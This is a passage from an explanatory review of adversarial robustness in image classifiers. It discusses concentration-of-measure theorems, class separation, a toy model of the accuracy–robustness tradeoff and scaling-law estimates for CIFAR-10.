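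Non-robust features may also explain the link between robustness and superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap between them. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers chose in advance which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. If the same holds for photographs, reduced superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

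*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of all images a network assigns to one class has far too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples would require reducing that number. If so, vulnerability is a property of what current networks learn, as in the superposition account, and better training could in principle change it.

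### Whether any classifier could resist

Some theorems suggest that no accurate classifier can be robust. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, any set containing a reasonable share of the data lies close to nearly all of the rest.

Suppose an image consisted of independent, normally distributed values with the same standard deviation. If a classifier makes mistakes on 1% of such images, at least half of all images lie within 2.33 standard deviations of a mistake, in ℓ2 distance. This is true for any number of values and however the mistakes are arranged, so only making fewer mistakes would help. A typical image with 3,072 values lies 55 standard deviations from the average image, so a mistake is relatively close.

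Three papers from 2018 apply this idea to different kinds of data. *Adversarial Spheres*, by Justin Gilmer and others, uses points on two concentric spheres. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, by Ali Shafahi and others, assumes the data is spread over a sphere or a cube and is not too dense anywhere. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, by Alhussein Fawzi and others, assumes that a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed random numbers.

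The conclusion depends on the data being spread out in this way, and a rough calculation suggests that photographs aren't. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues misclassified 9.17% of clean images. If pixel values were independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, at least 75% of images would lie within 0.5 of a misclassified input, so robust accuracy at that budget could not exceed 25%. Measured robust accuracy was 70.90%. The true figure may be lower, since a stronger attack could find more errors, but it would have to be nearly two-thirds lower to reach 25%.

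The calculation fails because neighbouring pixels vary together. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, the images spread by 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 in the direction of uniform brightness change. The theorem's distances grow with the largest spread in any direction, so it would guarantee only that half the images lie within 7.4 of a mistake, about 15 times the budget.

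Classes that are far apart also leave room for a robust classifier. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of size up to r. For two classes, it can use

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative image − distance to the nearest positive image) / 2r

and predict the sign. For a positive image the difference starts at 2r or more. A change of size r alters each distance by at most r, so the difference can't fall below zero.

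The same paper found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels is about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, or 54 grey levels. A budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only 16 grey levels, so there is a classifier that labels all these images correctly under every permitted change. But the formula for that classifier uses distances to every image in each class, including photographs not yet taken. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is far less accurate on photographs than a neural network.

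*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is learning a robust classifier that generalises, and stresses the amount of training data this takes. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the dimension of the data. Their own account also leads them to expect that robust training needs more data, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features learns less from each image. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained with 300 million synthetic images, which also fits this explanation.

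Human vision is another reason to doubt that vulnerability is inevitable, since people recognise most photographs despite a change of eight grey levels. This evidence is limited, because the images researchers show people are the worst cases for a network, and the worst cases for a person might be different. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to find them.

### Accuracy against robustness

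Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. But a pattern among existing models doesn't show that this tradeoff is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced a toy model in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and each example has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with an average of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it predicts y only slightly better than chance.

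The average of all 900 weak features has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its expected value of 0.1y is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average as its prediction is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn 1 into −1.

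No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. After the attack, an example usually has a strong feature that points to the true label and weak features that look exactly like those of the other class. The same combination occurs in 5% of unmodified examples, but there the weak features are right and the strong one is wrong. To be highly accurate on clean data, a classifier must rely on the weak features in those cases, which makes it misclassify the attacked examples. If its clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most (0.95/0.05)δ = 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

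If the strong feature is always right, the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears. A classifier could then be perfect on both, although standard training might still not find one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset, on which training with any standard loss produces an accurate but vulnerable classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is accurate and robust. The toy model also violates the separation condition, since examples with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

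CIFAR-10 seems closer to the case where accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Its classes are well separated, and the best robust network on the leaderboard is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the model with standard training. But the robust network's accuracy still falls by 20 points under attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates how much this gap could narrow with more computation. It fits curves to the robust accuracy of networks that differ in size, amount of training data and quality of synthetic images. The curves level off at about 90% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and approaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a new training method could change the curves.

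In a small test on images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer showed their original class. If both estimates are right, better training could recover up to 16 of the 26 percentage points between the leaderboard's best robust accuracy and 100%. The other 10 would be out of reach because a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small images show.
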